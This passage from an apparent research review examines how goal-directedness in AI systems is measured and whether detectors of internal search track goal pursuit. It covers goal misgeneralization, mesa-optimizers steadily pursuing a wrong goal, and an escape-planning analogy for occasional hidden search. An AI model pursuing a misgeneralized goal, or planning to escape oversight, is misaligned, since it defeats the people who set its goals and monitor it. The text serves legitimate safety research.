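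The clumsier walk therefore got the higher probability of being an agent's. This makes sense if the question is whether the triangle is an agent, because a long walk to a hard-to-reach place provides more evidence than a short one. But it means that the probability measures confidence in the classification, not how goal-directed the triangle is. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps got a 92% probability of being a device, although the device hypotheses predicted its moves almost as badly as the agent hypotheses did.

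The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. In one trial, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. The agent hypotheses did much better than the device hypotheses if they allowed for occasional changes of goal, but worse if each agent had to keep one goal throughout. For the same reason, an observer could classify a system made of shards as either an agent or a device.

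Orseau and colleagues also consider counting every computable rule as a device, with more weight on shorter programs. That blurs the distinction between agents and devices, because one possible device is a program that plans towards a goal, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Penalizing slow programs creates the opposite problem. The agent hypotheses aren't penalized for the time their planning takes, so everything may start to look like an agent unless they carry a penalty too. Orseau and colleagues accordingly call their definition of agency relative in the paper's subtitle.

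### How well a goal predicts the choices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal's predictions with those of uniform random choice instead of a device's, which gives a score that rises gradually. The measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the best-fitting goal-pursuing policy predicts a system's choices than random choice does.

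To compute it, a researcher first picks a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the supposed agent wants it. Many policies achieve the same average utility, so the researcher has to decide which one will represent an agent of that level of competence. MacDermott and colleagues take the most random one (the one with maximum entropy), because it assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

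π_β(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β · U(b))

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β expresses how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. The score of the system's real policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of actions and E_π is the average over the actions that the system really takes. In words, the researcher finds the β that predicts the system's choices best and subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess. For a sequence of decisions the researcher adds up the terms, and the utility of each action has to include what the agent can expect to gain later.

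Suppose a mouse has four actions, one of which leads to cheese, and takes that action 90% of the time. Give cheese a utility of 1 and everything else a utility of 0. The best-fitting policy also takes the cheese action with probability 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three, which requires β = ln 27, or about 3.3. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.0333) ≈ −0.63, while a uniform guess gives log₂(1/4) = −2. The mouse's score is the difference, about 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. A mouse that took the cheese action half of the time would score only about 0.21 bits, and one that took it a quarter of the time would score zero.

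The formula uses only the probabilities of the mouse's actions, so a planner and a lookup table that make the same choices get the same score, here 1.37 bits. Xu and Rivera's ratio also scores the two equally, but a search detector should flag only the planner.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change MEG, and it is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. It also has no sign, so a mouse with only two options scores as high for always walking away from the cheese as for always walking towards it, because a policy based on the cheese predicts both perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that a small change to the formula would make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy pursues the goal, and a larger problem offers more chances to collect that evidence. The maximum score therefore grows with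 the number of decisions and options (ten decisions with four actions each allow up to 20 bits), so raw scores from different tasks are not comparable.

When nobody knows the goal, the researcher can try a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. Any deterministic system, even a bottle cap, could then get a perfect score for its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher choose target variables that exclude the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

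They also prove that intermediate steps can look like goals. If a system's choices affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. An agent that steers towards something next week must also seem to steer towards something tomorrow, so researchers don't have to watch it indefinitely.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach the far corner while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. The optimal policy's score for the environment's own reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when they enlarged the goal from one square to four. Many policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. The optimal agent always headed for the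 nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal made up of only those squares predicted its route better.

Another test mixed random actions into the agent's behaviour. With 10% random actions, the agent scored only 2.4 for the environment's reward, although the mouse with four actions kept more than two-thirds of the maximum score at a similar error rate. The likely reason is that MEG models behaviour with policies of the form π_β, which make serious mistakes, such as stepping off a cliff, much less often than minor ones, whereas the noisy agent made both equally often. The agent still scored 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. A low score for a particular goal may therefore mean only that the system's mistakes differ from those MEG's model predicts.

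A MEG score also describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured, so a score from one environment is only a sample of graded goal-directedness, which concerns behaviour across varied conditions. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step and so spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest looking at how behaviour changes when a researcher intervenes on the system, which might separate a true goal from one that only predicts behaviour in the original conditions. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) likewise proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store goal information. MacDermott and colleagues concede that reverse-engineering a network might show which variables guide its behaviour more robustly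 than studying the behaviour itself, but in 2024 they thought behavioural methods were more practical.

### Ability and effort

A student who fails an exam may have been unable to pass or may not have tried. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures, including MEG, do not separate the two. (Tom Everitt worked on both papers.) They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses the capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as

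GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

where R is the system's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random actions, and R\* is what the system would achieve if it used its capabilities fully. If random building produces towers of 15 cm, a model's full abilities would produce 17 cm, and its real towers average 16 cm, then GD is 0.5.

To estimate R\*, the researchers test the parts of a task separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can from a set of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, with random errors of about 10%. In a separate test, the model estimates the height of just one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. A model that does worse than this simulated builder is not using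 its full ability.

In other tasks, the model has to make two towers as close in height as possible. Some versions only require it to name the best arrangement. Others also require it to build the towers, with a 20% chance at each step that a random action replaces its own and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia passage interrupts it. The hardest version also hides the block heights.

For the equal towers, Everitt and colleagues measure how many arrangements a model can think of, how accurately it evaluates them and how well it picks the best. These are the steps of explicit search, so the estimate of what a model could do is based on search, but the measurement of what it did depends only on the towers. A model that balanced towers by an excellent rule of thumb might score above 1, which the researchers would treat as a sign that they had misjudged its abilities.

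The tests, run in spring 2025, covered eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all since replaced by newer ones. They excluded reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but seemed to fall slightly short when they had to find out the blocks' heights themselves. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

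Performance did not reliably predict these scores. No model planned and built the equal towers perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used nearly all the ability they had shown on the separate subtasks. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost flawlessly when they only had to build, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so their scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not use all its ability.

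A model may also show such a gap because it can do each part of a task but can't combine them. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. They also ruled out the length of the text as the cause. But they excluded runs in which a model didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps. This happened mostly with smaller models, so the exclusion may have inflated their scores. The more serious limit for safety is that the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that neglected its blocks because it had another goal would score low, however hard it pursued that goal.

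### Consistent and varying errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look at what happens when a model fails. They reason that a model with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, and that a model with no coherent goal should fail in different ways on different attempts. They usually run a model at least 30 times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

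error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target, and variance is the spread of the results around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if all the errors are consistent and 1 if none are.

Suppose a model passes a coding problem's single automatic test on 60% of its attempts, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average squared error is 0.4. Its average score is 0.6, which is 0.4 below the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.16 and the remaining 0.24 is variance. Error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.4, or 0.6.

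Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, coding problems and questions about AI risk. The varying share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors, but on the hardest questions the varying share stayed level or grew with size, and the trend was noisy.

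They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer step by step as it descended towards the minimum of a simple function. The makers of these networks knew exactly what they had trained them to optimize, and variance still came to dominate the errors as the networks grew. (The optimizer moves a single candidate downhill, so this is not explicit search.)

From this they predict that capable systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal steadily. That prediction assumes that consistent error is a fair sign of a wrong goal, which is often untrue. A model that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail the same test every time, which gives an error-incoherence of zero. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence also always equals the pass rate p, because p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p. A model that improves from 10% to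 60% therefore becomes more "incoherent" merely by succeeding more often.

The measure is more useful as evidence against a wrong goal. A system that dependably pursues a wrong outcome has to fail in much the same way on each attempt, so scattered failures are evidence against such a goal, at least on that task. Consistent failures are only weak evidence for one. Neither MEG for the intended goal nor the score of Everitt and colleagues would distinguish scattered failures from consistent ones.

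### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals, and they do not think behaviour can settle whether a system has them either. Some of their objections concern goals that a system cannot reach or cannot miss. For example, a mouse may search for cheese in a maze that has none, or a black hole may replace the cheese and swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. No behaviour does better than random movement in these cases, so MEG is zero whether the mouse is eager or indifferent.

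Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking capability into account, as Everitt and colleagues do, could ease this problem. But if nothing the mouse can do beats random movement, R\* equals R₀ and the formula divides zero by zero. MacDermott and colleagues' interpretation of MEG offers a better reply. They treat MEG as a measure of evidence for a goal, and a lack of evidence does not show that the goal is absent. An observer cannot learn whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in a maze without any, and would need to test it in another maze.

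Deciding how finely to specify a goal is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. Adding a condition to any goal produces another candidate, and the choice of candidate affects the score. In CliffWorld, the same policy scored 18.9 for the four-square goal and 35.4 for the best-fitting one. Researchers can separate two candidates that predict different behaviour somewhere, for instance by replacing the cheese with cream cheese, but they can't separate all candidates this way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a proof by Bellot and colleagues that such inferences have strict limits when an agent's model of the world differs from the real one or when conditions change. For safety, though, researchers only need to separate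 candidates that would lead to importantly different behaviour, and whether the mouse also wants cream cheese may not matter.

MEG also treats one system as the agent and everything else as its environment. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice, A and B, that can smell the cheese and watch each other. If A walks away from the cheese, B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and whether A would bluff depends on what A expects B to do. Game theory offers ways to solve such problems, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A researcher could simplify the problem by holding B's policy fixed and scoring A against it, but A's score might change with a different companion.

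Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they call their own probability subjective. But a relative quantity need not be arbitrary. Everyone who uses the same frame of reference gets the same speed for a train, and once researchers agree on the environment, the target variables and the utility function, a policy has exactly one MEG score. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, but they would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence. This approach seems to face the same difficulty, because an observer who reports that an agent persists still has to specify what it persists in doing.

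### Do the measures agree?

If these all measured one construct, they should rank systems in a similar order. Everitt and colleagues found some evidence of this for their own measure. Their models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar for how readily a model rebuilt a fallen tower (except for the Gemini models) and how many times it measured a single block (except for Gemini 1.5 Flash). They used the median number of measurements because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating themselves, and the mean showed much less of a trend. These results are encouraging but limited. They cover eight models in one world of blocks, and a general readiness to keep going could produce much of the agreement.

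Across different research groups' measures, even a very simple case can produce complete disagreement. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between a blue door, which leads to its target, and a red door, which does not. These are the scores for four possible agents, with error-incoherence calculated as in the coding example:

| Agent | MEG, as a share of the maximum | Capability-conditioned score | Error-incoherence |
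|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks blue | 100% | 1 | Undefined (no errors) |
| Always picks red, but could always pick blue | 100% | −1 | 0 |
| Picks blue 60% of the time and can do no better | 3% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Picks blue 60% of the time, but could always pick it | 3% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The agent that always picks red gets the highest possible MEG and the lowest possible capability-conditioned score. Giving MEG a sign would remove that conflict, but the two measures would still disagree about the agent that picks blue 60% of the time and can do no better. That agent gets the highest capability-conditioned score because it does all it can, but its MEG is close to zero because its choices are nearly random. Both measures work as intended, since Everitt and colleagues set out to discount ability and MacDermott and colleagues did not.

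Other definitions differ more. Xu and Rivera's ratio is higher for policies that are optimal for many reward functions, whereas MEG is highest when a policy is the only optimal one for its goal. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes measuring how close a system comes to an ideal agent that balances curiosity against control over its surroundings, whatever its particular goal, but reports no experiments.

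These measures don't seem to capture a single construct. MEG, signed and taken over many environments, comes closest to graded goal-directedness, because a weak agent can be fully devoted to a goal and still achieve little, so a measure based on achievement would underrate it. A researcher who wanted to validate a search detector against behaviour would have to choose which construct to test before collecting any data. A detector whose output correlated only weakly with MEG might still track effort quite well, and whether that counted as success would depend on what its makers meant it to measure.

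## Can a system score high on one measure and low on the other?

A search detector could stand in for any behavioural measure of goal-directedness if explicit search and goal pursuit always occurred together. A mercury thermometer and a digital one work differently, but either will do because they agree apart from small random errors. If the digital one read ten degrees low in every humid room, its readings would depend on humidity as well as temperature. Similarly, occasional mismatches between search and goal pursuit would be tolerable, but a whole class of systems with one and not the other would be a serious problem.

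### Four systems in one grid

Suppose four systems move around a grid with some walls and 25 open squares, one of which is the goal. The planner generates routes, scores them by how quickly they reach the goal, and takes the best one. The rule table stores the first move the planner made from each of the other 24 squares. It looks up its current square and makes the listed move. The idle searcher runs the same search as the planner but ignores the result and moves at random. The random mover moves at random without searching.

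Each system scores 1 for search if it generates routes, scores them and picks the best, and 0 otherwise. For goal pursuit, it scores 1 if it always takes a shortest route and 0 if it does no better than random movement. (Maximum-entropy goal-directedness would divide the four in the same way.)

| System | Search | Goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 1 |
| Rule table | 0 | 1 |
| Idle searcher | 1 | 0 |
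| Random mover | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is zero. Half of the systems that search pursue the goal, and so do half of those that don't, so knowing whether a system searches doesn't help predict whether it pursues the goal. A stricter detector might count a search only if its result determines the action. The idle searcher would then score 0 for search, and the correlation would rise to 0.58, but the rule table would still pursue the goal perfectly without searching.

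The example includes one system of each kind by design, so it can't show how common each kind is. If training produced 45 planners, 45 random movers, 5 rule tables and 5 idle searchers, the correlation between the two measures would be 0.8, and a search detector would be a decent guide to goal pursuit. With 50 planners and 50 random movers, the correlation would be 1. A team has roughly this mix if its only controls are untrained networks.

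A trained network could search without pursuing what it searches for, though training has little reason to preserve a search that does nothing, like the idle searcher's. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues suggest in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that predicting people may require a process like their own decision-making, because people often act as optimizers. A network that predicts a chess player's moves might work out how the player could win without doing anything to bring about a win. They also argue that a system able to reason about optimization could probably reuse the same process to optimize for itself. One commenter doubted this, because being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't make a system able to photosynthesize, but allowed that optimization might be general enough to be an exception.

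### Moving the goal

So far the goal has stayed in one place, which makes the rule table look better than it is. Now suppose the goal moves to ten different squares in turn, and each system receives the goal's position. The table's maker copied the planner's choices for only six of these squares, which took 144 rules, and the table stands still when no rule applies. The planner reaches the goal at all ten squares, and the table reaches it at six. If we ignore the times the two randomly moving systems reach the goal by chance, the correlation between search and goal pursuit rises from 0 to 0.24.

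Next, the maker adds a rule to step towards the goal if it is in view and no other rule applies. Three of the four remaining places are visible from the starting square and a wall hides the fourth, so the table now reaches nine of the ten, and the correlation falls to 0.05. The new rule turns the direction of the goal into a move without comparing routes, so it isn't search. A further rule, such as following the wall until the goal comes into view, might let the table reach the tenth place.

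The table's goal pursuit rose from 6 out of 10 to 9 while its search score stayed at 0. Varying the conditions showed a difference between the table and the planner, but one general rule removed most of it.

Something similar happens when researchers vary the training of real agents. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Agents went for the coin much more often if its position was random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to reach it anywhere in the level. These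 results are only about behaviour, so the agents may have begun to search or may just have learned a better rule.

Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau and colleagues' agent-or-device test to paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Shortest paths to the goal's current position got a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and so did shortest paths to its old position after the goal had moved. A policy that knew only one route, and moved at random until it crossed that route, got only 0.07. A behavioural test that changes the starting point can therefore catch a rule table with very narrow coverage, but a table that covers enough starting points would pass.

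### Barnett's lunar lander

In 2019, in online posts responding to the definition of a mesa-optimizer, Matthew Barnett argued that a system could competently pursue the wrong thing without any internal search. His example is a spacecraft that learns to land on the moon. Landing pads are defined as the places between two flags, but every pad in training is also red, and the spacecraft learns to look for red ground. Its program could be a loop with three rules. It would run the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50% if the red ground is to the left, do the reverse if it is to the right, and run both at 35% if it is directly below. After training, the spacecraft arrives somewhere with blue landing pads and a red crater, and steers into the crater.

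The lander's program never compares courses of action, so a search detector should find no search. The lander's behaviour would still score high for pursuing red ground, because it heads there from many positions. Learning more about the world would not necessarily change where it goes, since it has already located the red ground correctly and its rules send it there.

Three rules are not enough for a dangerous machine, but Barnett argued that the same kind of loop could call on very powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or one that finds the fastest route to Paris. A reader objected that finding the fastest route is itself a search. Barnett agreed, but said the mistake lay in the outer loop that selects the subroutine, not in that search. A search detector would correctly flag this larger agent, and might even recover the search's objective of getting to Paris quickly. But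 that objective is harmless, and the detector would have missed the rule that sent the agent to Paris.

Evan Hubinger replied that an agent like this optimizes an objective that a switch selects, and fits the mesa-optimization framework well. He saw no reason to expect a network's objective to be smooth or uniform. He also did not think a fixed list of cases would defeat tools for inspecting networks, because such a list is easy to read. He was more worried about an agent whose objective changes in response to its own optimization, as human goals seem to.

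Barnett thought this made the word "objective" apply too easily. Suppose someone will study medicine if a coin lands heads and law if it lands tails. We could say that they are maximizing the chance of a medical career if the coin lands heads and of a legal career if it lands tails, but it is simpler to describe the rule they follow. In the same way, we could say that a calculator maximizes the probability of displaying whatever its program makes it display.

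Hubinger is probably right that three rules are easy to read, though thousands of nested rules might not be. But if a list of rules counts as an optimizer with a piecewise objective, then so does the rule table in the grid, and a detector that looks for candidate plans and their scores will miss both. His other objection is harder to answer. He accepted that simple agents can go wrong in the way Barnett described, but he thought, with considerable uncertainty, that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would require optimization.

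### Keys and chests

Barnett also proposed a game in which an agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Any key opens any chest, which uses up both, and the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes have many chests and few keys, so an agent that collects keys will keep running into chests and do well. Barnett predicted that the agent would go on collecting keys in a maze with many keys and few chests, where most of the keys are useless.

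Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a version of the game with twice as many chests as keys, then reversed the ratio. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of them. The game displays the keys an agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the displayed keys.

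Barnett had argued that a simple network could behave like this without search. It could move along the wall until a key came into view and then head for the key. It would select only in its last layer, by picking the move with the highest output. Langosco and colleagues' agents were feedforward networks, which process each screen in a single pass and keep no memory of earlier ones. Because they chase the keys on display, the agents seem to follow a rule of approaching anything shaped like a key, although a planner with a poor model of the game might make the same mistake.

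Before anyone ran the experiment Barnett proposed, people discussing it raised two doubts. The first was that an agent able to see the whole maze might learn to visit the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which would work equally well after the change. They suggested letting the agent see only a 5-by-5 area and giving it a memory, but Langosco and colleagues' agents collected surplus keys without any memory. The second doubt was that collecting keys would not show that the agent was a mesa-optimizer, because its policy might be too simple. Langosco and colleagues accept this, stating that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal without mesa-optimization and that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization.

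Even the agent's goal is uncertain. Langosco and colleagues describe it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead considers a goal that rewards both keys and chests. It treats this goal as hardly distinguishable from the intended one in levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, and uses levels with 10 keys and 3 chests to separate them. The agent's detour to a useless key is consistent with either account of its goal.

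### Why varied conditions may favour search

The best reason to expect search and goal pursuit to go together is that rules like these run out. Hubinger and colleagues make the argument with a simple model. An environment consists of N different situations, and each requires its own policy. Training has a total optimizing capacity of P bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still in contention. It can use this capacity to tune the network's responses to each situation directly. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure, which then contributes x bits of optimization to any situation when the network runs. The total for each situation is

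(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 bits, and a search procedure uses 400 of them but contributes 20 bits to each situation. With 10 situations, direct tuning gives each one 100 bits, while search plus tuning gives 60 + 20 = 80, so direct tuning does better. With 100 situations, direct tuning gives each one only 10 bits, while search plus tuning gives 6 + 20 = 26. Adding situations reduces the tuning available for each one but not the contribution from search. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. A plant's responses had to evolve in advance and therefore stayed simple, whereas an animal with a nervous system can work out what to do in surroundings that none of its ancestors encountered.

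Search is also compact. The table in the grid needed 24 rules for each position of the goal, so it would need 600 to cover all 25 positions. In a grid with 10,000 open squares it would need almost 100 million, and moving the walls would make most of them useless. The planner's program would stay the same length. Since training tends to favour simpler solutions, Hubinger and colleagues think it might find a general maze-solving search even when the training data contains only one long maze, because the search is shorter to describe than the list of turns.

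They acknowledge that other pressures work against search. A penalty on computing time favours rules worked out in advance. Training improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. It is an empirical question how far these pressures offset the advantage of a compact program.

The model's weakest assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. The rule "approach a visible goal" handled three new places at once, so N should count only situations that share no useful rule, and there may be far fewer of those. Search also doesn't work equally well everywhere because, as one commenter noted, it generalizes only if the system can identify its options and predict and evaluate their consequences. A program that plays chess by searching knows the rules exactly, but an agent in an unfamiliar building has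 to guess what is behind each door, and if it guesses badly, planning a route may work worse than following the exit signs.

### What varied competence requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related claim. A world model, in their sense, predicts how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n sub-goals, and that succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. If a transition really has probability p, researchers can recover it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

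√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, researchers can estimate a transition probability of 50% to within 10 percentage points.

The researchers get this estimate by giving the agent goals with two incompatible options. Suppose a door sometimes sticks. The agent can succeed by trying the door 100 times and having it open at most 40 times, or more than 40 times, but its first move commits it to one option. A competent agent usually picks the likelier one. The researchers repeat the choice with other numbers and see where the agent switches. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a version of the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

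The theorem strongly supports the view that flexible goal pursuit needs substantial knowledge of the world. But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that the agent plans. The proof uses only the agent's choices and applies to any architecture, so the theorem would also hold for a sufficiently large rule table, and researchers could extract the same world model from it. Such a table would be too large to build in practice. The theorem is therefore better evidence for search when combined with the argument from compactness, though a compact system could still use its predictions for something other than comparing plans.

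Richens and colleagues' main theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees the whole state of its world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, see only part of the world, and do well only on average. Nayebi turns predictions into bets. If an event has a 75% chance and the agent bets against it 30% of the time, it wins 60% of its bets instead of a possible 75%, a shortfall of one fifth. An agent with a smaller shortfall must bet on the likelier outcome more often, which requires some internal basis for telling likely events from unlikely ones. If two histories lead to the same current observation but require opposite confident bets, the agent also needs a memory that distinguishes them.

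Nayebi emphasizes that these requirements depend on the tasks. An agent needs to make only the distinctions its goals depend on, and one that pursues only immediate outcomes may not need an accurate world model. Richens and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that aims only at the next state, whose choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The lunar lander is close to this case because each of its rules responds to where the red ground is now.

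### Approximating search by degrees

Even if all this is right, heuristics might still replace search gradually. A commenter on "Conditions for Mesa-Optimization" argued that, on realistic tasks, a large enough collection of heuristics could reach any level of performance. The commenter's example was AlphaZero, which would probably still play chess very well without its tree search, and better with a larger network. A co-author of the post put its strength without tree search at about the level of an International Master, a strong player but far from superhuman. He also suspected that the network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. Both treated the difference as one of degree, but the commenter expected a larger network to need less internal search.

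Another participant described a game designed to defeat heuristics. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn a cryptographic function scrambles the result. After ten turns, the first player wins if the scrambled string begins with a 1. Players can't tell from patterns in the string which letter is better, so the obvious way to play well is to try out the possibilities. If the game always began with the same string, a rule table could still play well, because there would be only 1,023 positions in which to choose a letter. If each game began with a different random string, the table would have to be impossibly large. The commenter conceded the example and limited the claim to realistic tasks, but could not define them.

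This suggests that variety alone doesn't force a system to search. CoinRun levels vary endlessly, but "go to the coin" helps in all of them, whereas no rule can exploit the way the scrambled strings vary. If a system performs well on many new problems like the strings, and couldn't have memorized them, a negative result from a search detector is a reason to doubt the detector. On tasks with more regularity, the same result could mean either that the detector missed the search or that the system doesn't search.

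The amount of search can also change within a single system. One participant described watching his daughter learn a logic puzzle. At first she tried moves and took them back, but with practice she recognized solutions sooner, sometimes as soon as she saw the puzzle. When the puzzles became harder, she went back to trial and error. She was trying to solve the puzzles throughout, but a search detector's readings would have changed over time, and they would have been lowest when she was playing best.

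But even occasional search could matter a great deal. Another participant imagined a prisoner who spends most of his day reading and talking to other inmates, but works on an escape for an hour. Suppose the prison has five locks that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, a prisoner who only walks through open doors will find all five open about once in 100,000 attempts. A prisoner who plans can arrange for the locks to fail together. Most of his day looks like any other inmate's, so search might explain little of his behaviour overall, but a detector that noticed his hour of planning would still be useful.

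Search can also take place outside the system that behaves purposefully. An ant colony can find a route to food although no single ant compares routes, because many ants make the comparison through their combined behaviour. One conjecture holds that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be something agent-like in the program, in its history, or in the process that selected it. The rule table is consistent with this, since a planner made its choices before anyone wrote them down. Training is also a search through possible networks, so the conjecture could be true of every trained network that pursues a goal, including those in which a search detector correctly finds nothing.

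## Do networks trained on planning games search in the way planted ones do?

If any trained network searches without having search planted in it, it is probably one that plays a game where looking ahead helps. In chess, sacrificing a piece brings a benefit only several moves later, and no simple rule about the board separates good sacrifices from bad ones. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. Researchers have examined one network for each game in great detail, but it is still debatable whether either one searches.

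### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, combines a network with a separate tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network picks each move in a single pass and still reaches a rating over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Because it was trained to match the output of a tree search, it could have been copying a planner's choices without planning, as the rule table in the grid does.

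Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it stores information about a future move in the activations for the squares that move involves. To test this, they needed positions with a known best continuation, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded every puzzle that a weaker version of Leela could solve and, of the rest, kept the 22,500 that Leela itself solved. In one of them, White's knight moves to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

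If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, damaging what it stores about h4 should make it less likely to choose that move. Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered version of each puzzle, such as one with a piece removed, and picked alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square, at one layer, with those from the altered version, a technique called activation patching. At layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

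The next step was to find out how information about the third move reaches the first. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information between squares, and one of them, L12H12, often carries it from the third move's destination to the first move's. A single number controls how strongly it does so. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, and setting just this one to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

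Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its destination, so that the network could not compute what a rook there would attack. Across the pieces they tested, blocking a piece's heads in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe modelled on L12H12 predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, but the same probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters.

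This is strong causal evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one, at least in positions selected to require it. It doesn't show explicit search, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and acknowledge that they did not test whether the network compares several lines. A textbook chess search also has to work out the opponent's best reply, but patching the square of the second move, which is that reply, made little difference. They aren't sure why, though the replies in these puzzles may be obvious.

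### Patterns or calculation?

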